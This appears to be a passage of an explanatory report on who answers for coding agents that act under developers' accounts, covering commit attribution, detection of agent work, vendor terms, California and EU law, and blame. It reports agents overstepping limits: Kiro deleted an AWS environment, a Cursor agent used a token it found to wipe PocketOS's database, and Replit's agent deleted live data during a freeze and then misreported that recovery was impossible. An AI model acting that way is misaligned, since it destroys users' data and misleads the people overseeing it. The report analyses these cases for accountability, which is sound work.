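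Some evidence separates these explanations, because the description of agent mode changed while it kept running in the same place. McKay, in *GitHub Copilot Adds New Agent Mode to Automate Coding Tasks*, quotes Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, as saying that Copilot was moving "from pair to peer programmer". By May it was again described as a pair programmer, and in both periods it acted under the developer's account. This is only modest evidence against the name having set the default, because "peer" and "pair" are close in meaning and GitHub might have picked either word after building the software.

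Supervision has also changed, since agents in VS Code can now keep working after Dana closes the project. They still use her account, whether they run on her laptop or on an office workstation where she is logged in. Whether the machine already holds a person's login seems to matter more than whether it is near the developer.

The older convention explains access better than the product framing does. It predates Copilot, applies to extensions unrelated to AI, and accounts for both Claude Code and the split within Copilot. The name could still have helped keep the convention in place.

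### What the name may still explain

The operating system affects what an agent can access more than it affects who gets credit for the agent's work. Until June 2026, GitHub's generated release notes credited pull requests by its cloud agent to "@copilot". According to *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), they now credit the developer who asked for the work, "with @copilot". GitHub said that this gives people recognition for work they do with the agent. The credit changed because GitHub chose to describe the work differently, not because the agent had moved to the developer's computer or started using the developer's keys.

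The framing might also explain why GitHub still let Copilot use the developer's own access in 2025. There was not much reason to worry about that access in 2021, when Copilot only suggested text and made little use of it. Once Copilot could run commands, GitHub could have offered developers a separate, limited credential for it, but it relied on approvals instead. The work of building something new may be enough to explain this, but a team that thought of Copilot as the developer's partner might never have considered the alternative.

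Internal records from the months before agent mode could help settle this. If GitHub's engineers proposed a separate identity and dropped it because developers would have had to log in to everything twice, the older convention would be enough to explain the result. If they rejected it because a pair programmer should work as the developer, the framing would have had a direct effect. Records with no discussion of the question would be harder to interpret, since the team could have overlooked it because of the metaphor or because every other extension works the same way.

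To compare many products, researchers would need to hold fixed where the agents run. They could take agents that run on developers' own computers, sort them by how their makers first described them, and check whether those sold as teammates or contributors more often have their own credentials. The descriptions would have to date from before the makers settled the design, because a company may choose the word "teammate" after it has built a separate account for the agent. Experiments that show people the same agent under different labels can measure how the labels affect users, but they can't show why a company gave the agent its access.

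Cloud agents could provide the opposite test. If agents sold as pair programmers used the developer's login even on a new server, while agents sold as contributors had their own accounts there, the operating system could not explain the difference. Copilot's cloud agent can't settle this by itself, because GitHub gave it a new description and a new place to run at the same time.

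## Can anyone tell afterwards whether the developer or the agent acted?

Suppose Sam finds a bug in the refund code and wants to know whether Dana or Dana's agent wrote it. Sam will probably start with the project's git history, which lists an author for every change. If the agent ran on Dana's laptop with the usual settings, the history lists Dana as the author either way.

### What a commit records

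A commit holds a snapshot of the project's files, a reference to the commit before it, and up to four kinds of information about who made it:

| Part of the commit | What it should show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the change | Text from git's settings |
| Committer | Who added the change to the history | Text from git's settings |
| Signature (optional) | Whose key signed the commit | A calculation that needs a private key |
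| Trailers (optional) | Other contributors, sign-offs and so on | Text at the end of the commit message |

The author and committer are usually the same person, but they can differ. When a Linux maintainer accepts a patch sent by email, for example, git records the contributor as the author and the maintainer as the committer. Git doesn't verify either name, so Dana could make a commit in Sam's name by typing Sam's name and email address into a settings file.

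A signature is much harder to fake. Git uses a private key to calculate a code from the commit's contents, including both names and the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has altered the commit since. GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on commits that pass.

The badge shows that something with access to Dana's key signed this exact commit, but not who wrote the code or who ran git. If ssh-agent holds the unlocked key, a coding agent outside a sandbox can get a signature the same way it gets permission to push. The signature could then mislead Sam more than a bare name would, because "Verified" looks like proof that Dana made the commit.

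Some developers keep their signing key on a small device that they have to touch for each signature. An agent can't touch it, so the signature shows that a person was there. But a developer may touch the device out of habit, and the signature looks the same whether or not they read the change.

### Names and labels for local agents

When a coding agent runs on a developer's own machine, most labels identifying its work are text in the commit message. A common one is the "Co-authored-by" line, which GitHub introduced so that human collaborators could share credit. Claude Code adds this line to its commits, along with another that reads "Generated with Claude Code".

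Some developers dislike this use of the line. One participant in *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a discussion on the Python forum, calls it a marketing gimmick. The participant argues that Git stores an email address beside the author's name so that people can reach whoever is responsible for the code, and that "there's no point emailing copilot about anything".

That is a good objection if an author is the person who answers for the code. But Sam is asking how the code came to exist, and listing the tool as a co-author helps answer that even if it can't read email. The kernel's "Assisted-by" tag avoided the confusion by naming the tool without calling it an author.

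A developer can also make the agent the named author. OpenAI's Codex has a configuration file where developers can set environment variables for the commands it runs, and git takes the author's name from GIT_AUTHOR_NAME if that variable is set. If Dana sets it to "Codex" and supplies an author email address, the commits that Codex makes will name Codex as author and Dana as committer, though Codex will still push them with Dana's key. But if Codex edits the files and Dana commits them from an ordinary terminal, git names Dana as both.

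Cursor, another coding agent, often appears in the committer field. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found a committer called "cursoragent" in 92.5% of a large set of Cursor pull requests.

*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes much fuller labels, which list the tool, the model, the task, and every prompt with the agent's reply. Sam could then compare what Dana asked for with what the agent did. Developers could put this in the commit message or in git notes, comments that git stores separately from the commit. Notes keep the history readable, but git doesn't normally copy them when developers share their work, so Sam might never receive them.

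### Copilot as an uninvited co-author

In April 2026 Microsoft made one of these labels automatic for people who use VS Code, and it withdrew the change two weeks later:

| VS Code version | Public release | When VS Code credited Copilot by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 4 March | Never |
| 1.117 | 22 April | For any AI-generated code, including autocomplete |
| 1.118 | 29 April | For code from chat or an agent |
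| 1.119 | 6 May | Never |

The setting adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to a commit. According to VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), it applies only to commits made inside VS Code, not on the command line or in other git programs. So the line would be missing from a commit that an agent made by running "git commit" in a terminal, even though that agent did more of the work than one that leaves the commit to Dana.

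It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* traces the change to Courtney Webster, a Microsoft product manager who proposed switching the default to the broadest option. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team approved it on 16 April. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026), the release notes for the version that delivered the change, didn't mention it. A week later, VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) announced automatic credit, but only for chat and agent work.

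By then developers had found Copilot's name on work they had done without it. On the forum Hacker News, adithyassekhar complained in *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* of getting the co-author line without using Copilot at all. Microsoft later explained that a bug had credited Copilot with code completions from other sources, even for people who had turned off all of VS Code's AI features. VS Code added the line after the developer had finished the commit message, so developers had no chance to delete it before it entered the history.

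Accounts differ on whether Microsoft knew about the bug. Its written explanation says testing did not find it. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Vasyura confirmed in a separate comment that testers had caught it and it shipped anyway. A participant in another Hacker News thread, *Update on "Co-authored-by: Copilot" in commit messages*, says the same but cites a comment on the same site, so may also be relying on Vasyura's remark. Vasyura's public apology for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation" is consistent with either account.

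They also disagree about the motive for labeling. Vasyura said that some customers expected VS Code to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools already did. One commenter suspected that Microsoft wanted the free publicity that Claude and Codex were getting from their labels. Brauner had made a similar complaint about model names in the kernel.

One of developers' two complaints was that Copilot got false credit. It was listed as co-author on work by people who hadn't used it, and on work by a developer named dhimmel, who had let autocomplete change a single variable name. If that counted, dhimmel argued, every tool that automatically tidies up code should be a co-author too.

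The other complaint was about disclosure. A user quoted by Windows Central never wanted these lines and had no warning that VS Code would start adding them. Someone reading the history might think the user had used an AI tool the company had not approved, which "could cost people their jobs".

Fixing the bug would answer only the first complaint. If VS Code had detected Copilot's work perfectly, it would have given people who wrote their own code no reason to object, but it would also have more reliably exposed people who used Copilot without saying so. Their employers might see that as the purpose of keeping a record.

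Microsoft has since promised never to credit Copilot for changes that don't involve AI, and to ask for the user's consent before adding the line. It also pointed to a proposal to use "Assisted-by" instead. Asking for consent is fair to developers, who put their names to these commits, but it makes the label less useful to Sam. A commit without one might be Dana's own work or an agent's work that Dana preferred not to mention.

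A false label is also awkward to remove. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so correcting a message changes the identifier of that commit and every later one. Everyone with a copy of the project then has to switch to the new history. This problem arose in a project belonging to 3GPP, the organisation that develops mobile phone standards, where a developer asked in *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to have a single Copilot line removed.

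### How much agent work carries a label

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much agent work goes unlabelled, because unlabelled work is hard to find. The amount may be large, since disclosures in the Linux kernel fell far short of one maintainer's guess at how many contributors used AI.

Researchers often rely on AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. Copilot and Devin, another agent, open pull requests from their own accounts, so their work was easy to identify. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so AIDev includes its work only where the "Co-authored-by" line is still there. All 458 of the Claude Code pull requests that Ghaleb took from AIDev therefore have the line, and they can't be used to estimate how often developers remove it.

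AIDev also counts 6,618 pull requests as human because they came from people's accounts. Ghaleb searched these for explicit signs of AI, such as an agent's name in a co-author line or a link to an agent's session, and found them in 334, or 5%. That is a minimum, because the search could find only pull requests whose submitters had left those signs in.

### Recognising agent work without a label

Ghaleb has also tested whether software can recognise an agent from its pull requests. The first study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), used 33,580 pull requests from five agents. Ghaleb measured 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of the commit messages and the number of comments in the code, and trained a program to tell the agents apart.

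The program had an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines the share of an agent's pull requests it finds with how often it is right when it names that agent. It did much worse on Claude Code, finding only 57% of its pull requests. The study included no human pull requests, so it could show that Codex differs from Copilot but not that either differs from a human developer like Dana.

AgenTag, which Ghaleb published in August, added AIDev's human pull requests and removed the agents' labels before measuring anything. A "Co-authored-by" line makes a one-line commit message look longer, so a program can treat the label as part of the agent's writing style. Removing the labels cut the share of Copilot's commit messages that counted as multi-line from 55% to 2%.

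AgenTag turns the title, description, commit messages and code of each pull request into lists of numbers and adds the 41 measurements. It then learns to place pull requests from the same agent close together, and assigns a new one to the agent whose group is nearest. Using everything except the code, it scored 0.96 out of 1 at naming the right agent. The average across the five agents was lower, at 0.84, because it did best on Codex, which supplied 65% of the examples.

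The agents were much easier to identify from their descriptions and commit messages than from their code. In a sample with a more even mix of agents, the descriptions and commit messages alone scored 0.89, while code alone scored 0.59. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Claude Code tended to write long messages with bullet points.

To find out how much the labels helped, Ghaleb ran the text-only version with and without them:

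| Agent | F1 with labels | F1 without labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Ghaleb concludes that most agents have a style that can be recognised even without their labels. The last row is the most relevant to Sam because Claude Code, of the agents in the study, works most like Dana's, on the developer's machine and under the developer's account. It was also the hardest to recognise, which may be partly because the program had so few examples of its work to learn from.

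Sam may only need to know whether an agent was involved, not which one. AgenTag scored 0.89 on that question, or 0.85 using only the title and description. Ghaleb also compared human and agent work from the same group of projects and tested the program on projects it had never seen. It still scored 0.81 from the title and description, so it had not just learned that people and agents work on different kinds of project.

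These scores are good enough for estimating how much agent work a large collection contains, but not for accusing anyone. Suppose a project receives 1,000 unlabelled pull requests, 100 written by agents and 900 by people, and the program misclassifies about 11% of each group. It would flag 89 of the agents' pull requests and 99 of the people's, so more than half of the pull requests it flagged would be people's own work.

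The program also flagged 10.5% of AIDev's human pull requests as probably the work of an agent. Ghaleb treats this as an upper limit on the hidden agent work, but the true figure could be higher. The program's training examples of human work included some agent work, so it may have learned to classify similar work as human.

Because the program relies heavily on writing, it may be detecting who described a change rather than who made it. If Dana writes the fix and asks an agent for the description, the pull request may look like an agent's, and the reverse could happen if Dana describes an agent's fix in two plain sentences. Ghaleb points out that a developer could also tell the agent to write more like a person.

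Styles also change over time. When Ghaleb trained the program on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, the score for Claude Code fell to 0.43, even though the collection covered only about seven months, ending in July 2025. The agents have changed a great deal since then, so a company that wanted to use AgenTag now would need newer examples.

### Actions that leave no commit

Even a perfect label on every commit would cover only part of what an agent does. An agent can delete a database, read a password file, restart a server or send an email without changing anything in git. It can also overwrite a branch on GitHub, which can remove commits and their labels from that branch.

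For these actions, Sam would need a record of the commands themselves. VS Code 1.110 added a panel that showed an agent's tool calls as they happened, but at first they were lost when the session ended. Version 1.118 added an experimental feature that stores chat history and the files an agent touched in a database on the developer's own machine. The database helps Dana remember what happened yesterday, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute, because both Dana and an agent running under Dana's account could ordinarily alter it.

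*Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) describes a better option that uses a standard format called OpenTelemetry. Each request to an agent produces an entry, with entries beneath it for every tool the agent used. A company can collect these on its own server, where an agent on a laptop can't easily change them. Somebody has to turn the feature on first and choose where the entries go.

Suppose a request under Dana's AWS role deletes a folder of customer files at 3:12 p.m. Amazon's log shows the role and the time. If the company was also collecting log entries from Dana's agent, and one shows it running the delete command at 3:12, Sam can be fairly sure that the agent did it. If there is no such entry, Dana may have typed the command, or the agent may have started a test script that deleted the files, in which case its entry shows only that it ran the tests.

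## Who is held responsible, in contracts and after failures

Suppose Sam's logs show that Dana's agent deleted the customer files. The company still has to work out who pays for the loss and who is responsible for preventing another. In its contract with the agent's vendor, the company probably agreed to bear most of the risk itself.

### What customers agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including Copilot, Cursor, Replit and the services behind ChatGPT and Claude. Treude started with an earlier study's list of 90 AI coding assistants, checked it against industry summaries, and kept tools whose terms were public. Two researchers read the documents independently. They sorted the clauses into four groups (ownership, liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use) and discussed unclear cases until they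 agreed.

Vendors generally give customers whatever rights they have in the code and leave customers responsible for it. OpenAI's terms let users own the output but require them to check that it is accurate and suitable. GitHub's Copilot terms make users responsible for ensuring that a suggestion doesn't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

Vendors also limit what they might have to pay. They offer few warranties, which are promises that a product will work properly, and some ask the customer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses or legal costs. The terms that Treude collected in February 2026 include these:

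| Vendor and terms | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | The customer uses the service at their own risk, and Anthropic's total liability stops at the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cursor | The customer defends Cursor's maker against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content the customer submitted |
| JetBrains | The customer covers claims over inputs and outputs |
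| Replit | The customer covers any loss Replit suffers because of the customer's use |
| OpenAI, business customers | OpenAI covers some claims over output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features |

If Dana had paid Anthropic $60 under the consumer terms and Claude destroyed work worth $50,000, the cap would limit Anthropic's liability to $100. The terms also cover "Actions", which they define to include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, so Anthropic evidently had agents in mind when it wrote them.

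OpenAI's business terms are the main example of a vendor protecting its customer. If an outsider sued Dana's company, claiming that code from Codex copied their own, OpenAI might have to cover the claim. It could refuse if Dana had ignored a citation showing where the code came from, and the protection excludes test versions of OpenAI's products. It also covers only claims over output, so it would be of little use to a company whose agent had deleted the company's database.

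OpenAI prohibits users from representing output as human-generated when it wasn't. The usual way of recording an agent's work comes close to doing that, because the commit names only Dana as the author of code that Codex wrote. But git adds Dana's name automatically, and few people would call it a lie.

Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as "an extension of user intent", so that delegating a task to an agent counts as using a tool. The phrase is Treude's description of the clauses' effect, not a vendor's wording. The clauses hold Dana equally responsible whether she accepts one line of autocomplete or lets an agent work unattended all night. Treude thinks this made sense for autocomplete but fits agents badly, and suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and releasing the result.

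The study is preliminary, and its coverage of companies is uneven. For Anthropic, it covers consumer terms and a usage policy but not the contract a business would sign. For Amazon, it has only a 2023 service-level agreement for CodeWhisperer, an assistant older than Kiro, and Treude quotes no clauses from it. Treude also aimed to describe the contracts' language, not to predict how a court would apply it.

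These contracts are weak evidence for the instrument view. Software companies refused to give warranties long before they sold agents, and a vendor's lawyers would want the customer to carry the risk whatever they thought an agent was. The contracts also bind only the vendor and its customer, so they don't determine whether Dana's employer can fairly blame Dana, or whether someone whose files the agent deleted can sue the company.

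### The Kiro outage

Amazon made the agent, employed the person using it, and ran the service that failed, so no contract with a vendor could settle who was at fault. Amazon and some of its employees disagreed about who was.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let the coding agent Kiro make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The outage affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

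Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

The employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. The senior employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said the Q Developer incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

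Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon blamed the December outage on "user error, not AI error". The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and a spokesperson told The Stack that the problem was the user's access, not the AI's autonomy. Unless its settings are changed, Kiro asks the user for permission before it acts, and users choose which actions are open to it. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manually typed command could have caused the same problem, and said elsewhere that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

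Much of this is persuasive. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the request, whatever Kiro decided. The outage therefore could not have happened without the overly broad role. People who hold the separate-actor view would agree, since they want limits enforced from outside the agent.

But the role alone could not have caused the deletion. According to the employees, Kiro chose to use it to delete the environment. The change also went ahead without a second person checking it. The engineer must have either approved Kiro's plan or let Kiro act without asking, and the public accounts don't make clear which. The difference matters because an engineer who read "delete the environment" and clicked "yes" made an ordinary mistake, whereas one who had turned off the prompts may never have seen the plan.

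Amazon is right that a person could have typed the same command, so the outage was possible without AI. To find out whether Kiro made it more likely, Amazon would need to compare how often Kiro and engineers with the same role would delete and rebuild a live environment when faced with the same problem. It published no such comparison. A company that records its agents' actions under its operators' names would also struggle to collect these figures.

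It is also unclear which user made the error. The engineer may have chosen a role that was too powerful, or somebody else may have misconfigured the role without the engineer knowing. In the second case, the engineer would be close to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and gave staff more training. The Decoder thinks that adding these safeguards only after the outage is hard to reconcile with calling it a user error. That is a weak objection, because peer review catches human mistakes too. But if one badly configured role had been the whole problem, correcting it would have been enough. Amazon also decided that one person's judgement, with or without an agent, was not a sufficient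 check on changes to a live system. GitHub and GitLab reached a similar conclusion about approving an agent's code. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not explained who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered an agent's access.

Amazon may have had commercial reasons to defend Kiro. It sells the tool to other companies, and Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use it every week. Futurism notes that Amazon advertises Kiro as "autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with treating the tool's choices as irrelevant when something breaks. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had their own motives, such as disliking the pressure to use AI.

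A similar dispute about Amazon's shopping site followed in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a staff meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI had written none of the code at fault. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. "User error" is a better description here than in the Kiro case, because the engineer had a chance to question the advice before acting on it.

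### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

On 24 April 2026, another agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes giving a routine task to Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and did so using a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

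To do this, the agent needed access to Railway, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. (An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a service.) Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

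The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April.

Railway describes the credential the same way. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API accepted the command as it would have from a person or an automated build job.

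The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick. PocketOS could have had a narrower token, but apart from a login system meant for outside apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live system, even a token restricted to that system might have been able to delete its data.

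This case fits the idea of an agent as an extension of its user less neatly than the Kiro case does. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. According to Crane, nobody made that decision. The agent had access because the token was on the machine and the agent could read the files there, which is a clear example of ambient authority.

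Giving the agent its own Railway account would not have prevented the deletion either, because the agent could still have found and used Crane's token. A sandbox that hid the file would have prevented it. If the volume had been deleted through Railway's dashboard, the deletion could have been undone within 48 hours, but deletions through the API were immediate.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and the lack of any confirmation step. He also contacted a lawyer. Many people online blamed Crane instead, according to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault", 2026). Railway changed its API so that all deletions now wait 48 hours, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to make clearer what each token can do. Tom's Hardware interpreted this response as admitting some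 of the blame, and had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

The critics are right that storing a powerful token in an ordinary file is risky, and that PocketOS should have kept a recent backup somewhere else. But Crane had followed much of the usual advice. The agent was working in a test environment, used what was then Anthropic's best model, and was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, though these instructions did not limit what the token could do.

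### Replit and the shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. Replit also hosts the apps people make with the agent. Lemkin was "vibe coding", or describing what he wanted and letting AI write the software. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

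Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Its agent had direct access to the database because apps on Replit used the same one for testing and for live data. In its account, SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and answered that it had never occurred to the team that testing and live data would share a database.

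The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself (Fortune, 2025). This is a reason to be careful with the "confession" in Crane's title. Crane asked the agent that deleted the volume why it had done so, and treated its list of the rules it had broken as evidence of what went wrong. The list may be accurate, but a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour even when the explanation is false. Logs and Railway's own account are better evidence.

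Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

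That was more generous than Replit's contract. The terms Treude examined are dated 8 August 2025, less than three weeks after Masad's apology. In them, Replit accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content on its service and requires customers to cover losses that their use causes the company. A company can take the blame in public when its reputation is at stake without accepting a legal duty to do so again.

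The three incidents compare as follows:

| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Replit's agent, working for Lemkin | Kiro, working for an AWS engineer | Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Whose credentials | The database access that Replit's platform gave its agent | The engineer's AWS role | A Railway token that Crane had created for another purpose |
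| Who blamed whom | Lemkin blamed the agent and Replit; Replit's chief executive accepted that the platform had failed | Employees pointed to the AI tool and the missing approval; Amazon blamed user error | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; people online blamed Crane; Railway admitted weaknesses in its API |
| What changed | Separate test and live databases, better recovery, a planning mode | Peer review for production access, staff training | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API, later deletion of backups |

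Only Kiro clearly acted with its user's own access. Replit's agent had access that came from the platform, and it did as much damage with that as it could have done with Lemkin's login. All three agents had permission to destroy live data while working on something that didn't require it, and each chose a destructive step that nobody had asked for.

Although the people involved argued about blame in quite different ways, each company that ran the system changed it so that one bad decision would do less harm. Amazon did this even while insisting that a user was at fault.

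Three well-known failures can't show how often agents cause damage, or how companies assign blame when an incident stays private. Most of the details also come from people defending a product or a reputation. The Kiro case is the least certain, because the employees were anonymous and Amazon has published only a short statement.

### An excuse that California has ruled out

None of these companies argued that it was blameless because an AI had acted on its own. That argument would no longer work in California courts because of a state law, AB 316. The governor signed it in October 2025, after the Assembly passed the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

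Under the California law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This gives legal force to part of the accountability argument.

AB 316 does not make anybody liable by itself, so a person who sues still has to show that the defendant broke some other legal duty, for example by being careless. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

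Suppose a car rental company in California sued over an incident like the one at PocketOS. Under AB 316, the company that used the agent, the maker of the coding tool and the developer of the model could not argue in their defense that the agent had acted on its own. They could still blame one another, and they could blame the hosting company for its tokens. AB 316 would apply to the hosting company only if it had also developed, modified or used the AI, though the plaintiff might be able to sue it on other grounds.

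The word "used" seems broad enough to cover an individual developer as well as an employer. But the employer is usually the more attractive target for a claim, because it has more money and is generally responsible for what its staff do at work.

AB 316 would also not bar Amazon's defence of Kiro, because the law prevents a company from blaming its AI, and Amazon blamed a person instead. The harder arguments after these incidents were about which people and companies were at fault, and AB 316 does not change the existing law on that question.

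### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has gone further by making software companies liable for some harm even if they were not careless. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the EU has since corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

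The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect.

According to the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, as an agent can, should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The recitals also state that warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that the agent may make mistakes would not be enough to protect its maker. A company also can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, as Reed Smith explains, so a clause like Anthropic's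 $100 cap would not defeat a valid claim.

The directive protects only individuals, however, and only against certain kinds of harm. Suppose Dana, at home in Germany, asks an agent to tidy a folder of family photographs and it deletes them. A recovery firm charges €800 to get them back. If the agent was defective, Dana could claim the €800 from its maker. If Dana had a free backup, there would be no financial loss to claim for. If Dana also used the photographs for work, the directive would not cover them, because it excludes data that people use even partly for work.

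That exclusion rules out claims for most of the damage coding agents do at work. PocketOS is a company and its database was professional data, so it would have no claim under the directive. Its customers were businesses too. A family that found no car waiting and had to pay for a taxi would have suffered only a financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover on its own.

The directive matters more for companies that sell software. If Dana's company sells a heating controller and a bug in the controller's code starts a house fire, the company is liable as the manufacturer of a defective product. The company is liable whether Dana or an agent wrote the bug, and regardless of whose name is on the commit.

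The effect of the two laws on each party is roughly this:

| Party | California's AB 316 | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the agent or model | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Liable without fault if a defective product causes covered harm |
| Company that uses an agent internally | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Not liable merely for using it |
| Company that sells software an agent helped write | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Liable as the manufacturer of its own product |
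| Individual developer | Probably the same, if sued for using the AI | Not a manufacturer merely by working for one |
| Business that loses its data | Can sue if another law gives it a claim | No compensation |

The directive also makes importers and distributors liable in some circumstances. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a coding agent as a hobby would not be liable under it.

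The rules will take effect unevenly. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, but by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new directive. Vendors update coding agents so often that many could soon come under it, and courts will have to decide which updates count as substantial.

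The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, so a European company whose agent deletes its database can still sue for breach of contract or negligence. A claim against the vendor would depend first on their contract, in which the company may have agreed to use the agent at its own risk.

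## Do developers control what they answer for?

A contract can leave Dana's company to pay for an agent's mistake, and the company can then blame Dana for starting the agent. Whether that is fair depends partly on what Dana could have done to prevent the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the person blamed had much less control than the public assumed.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

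### The accidents behind the idea

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The operators did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

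In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the computers handed control to the pilots. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which prepared them poorly for taking over the controls.

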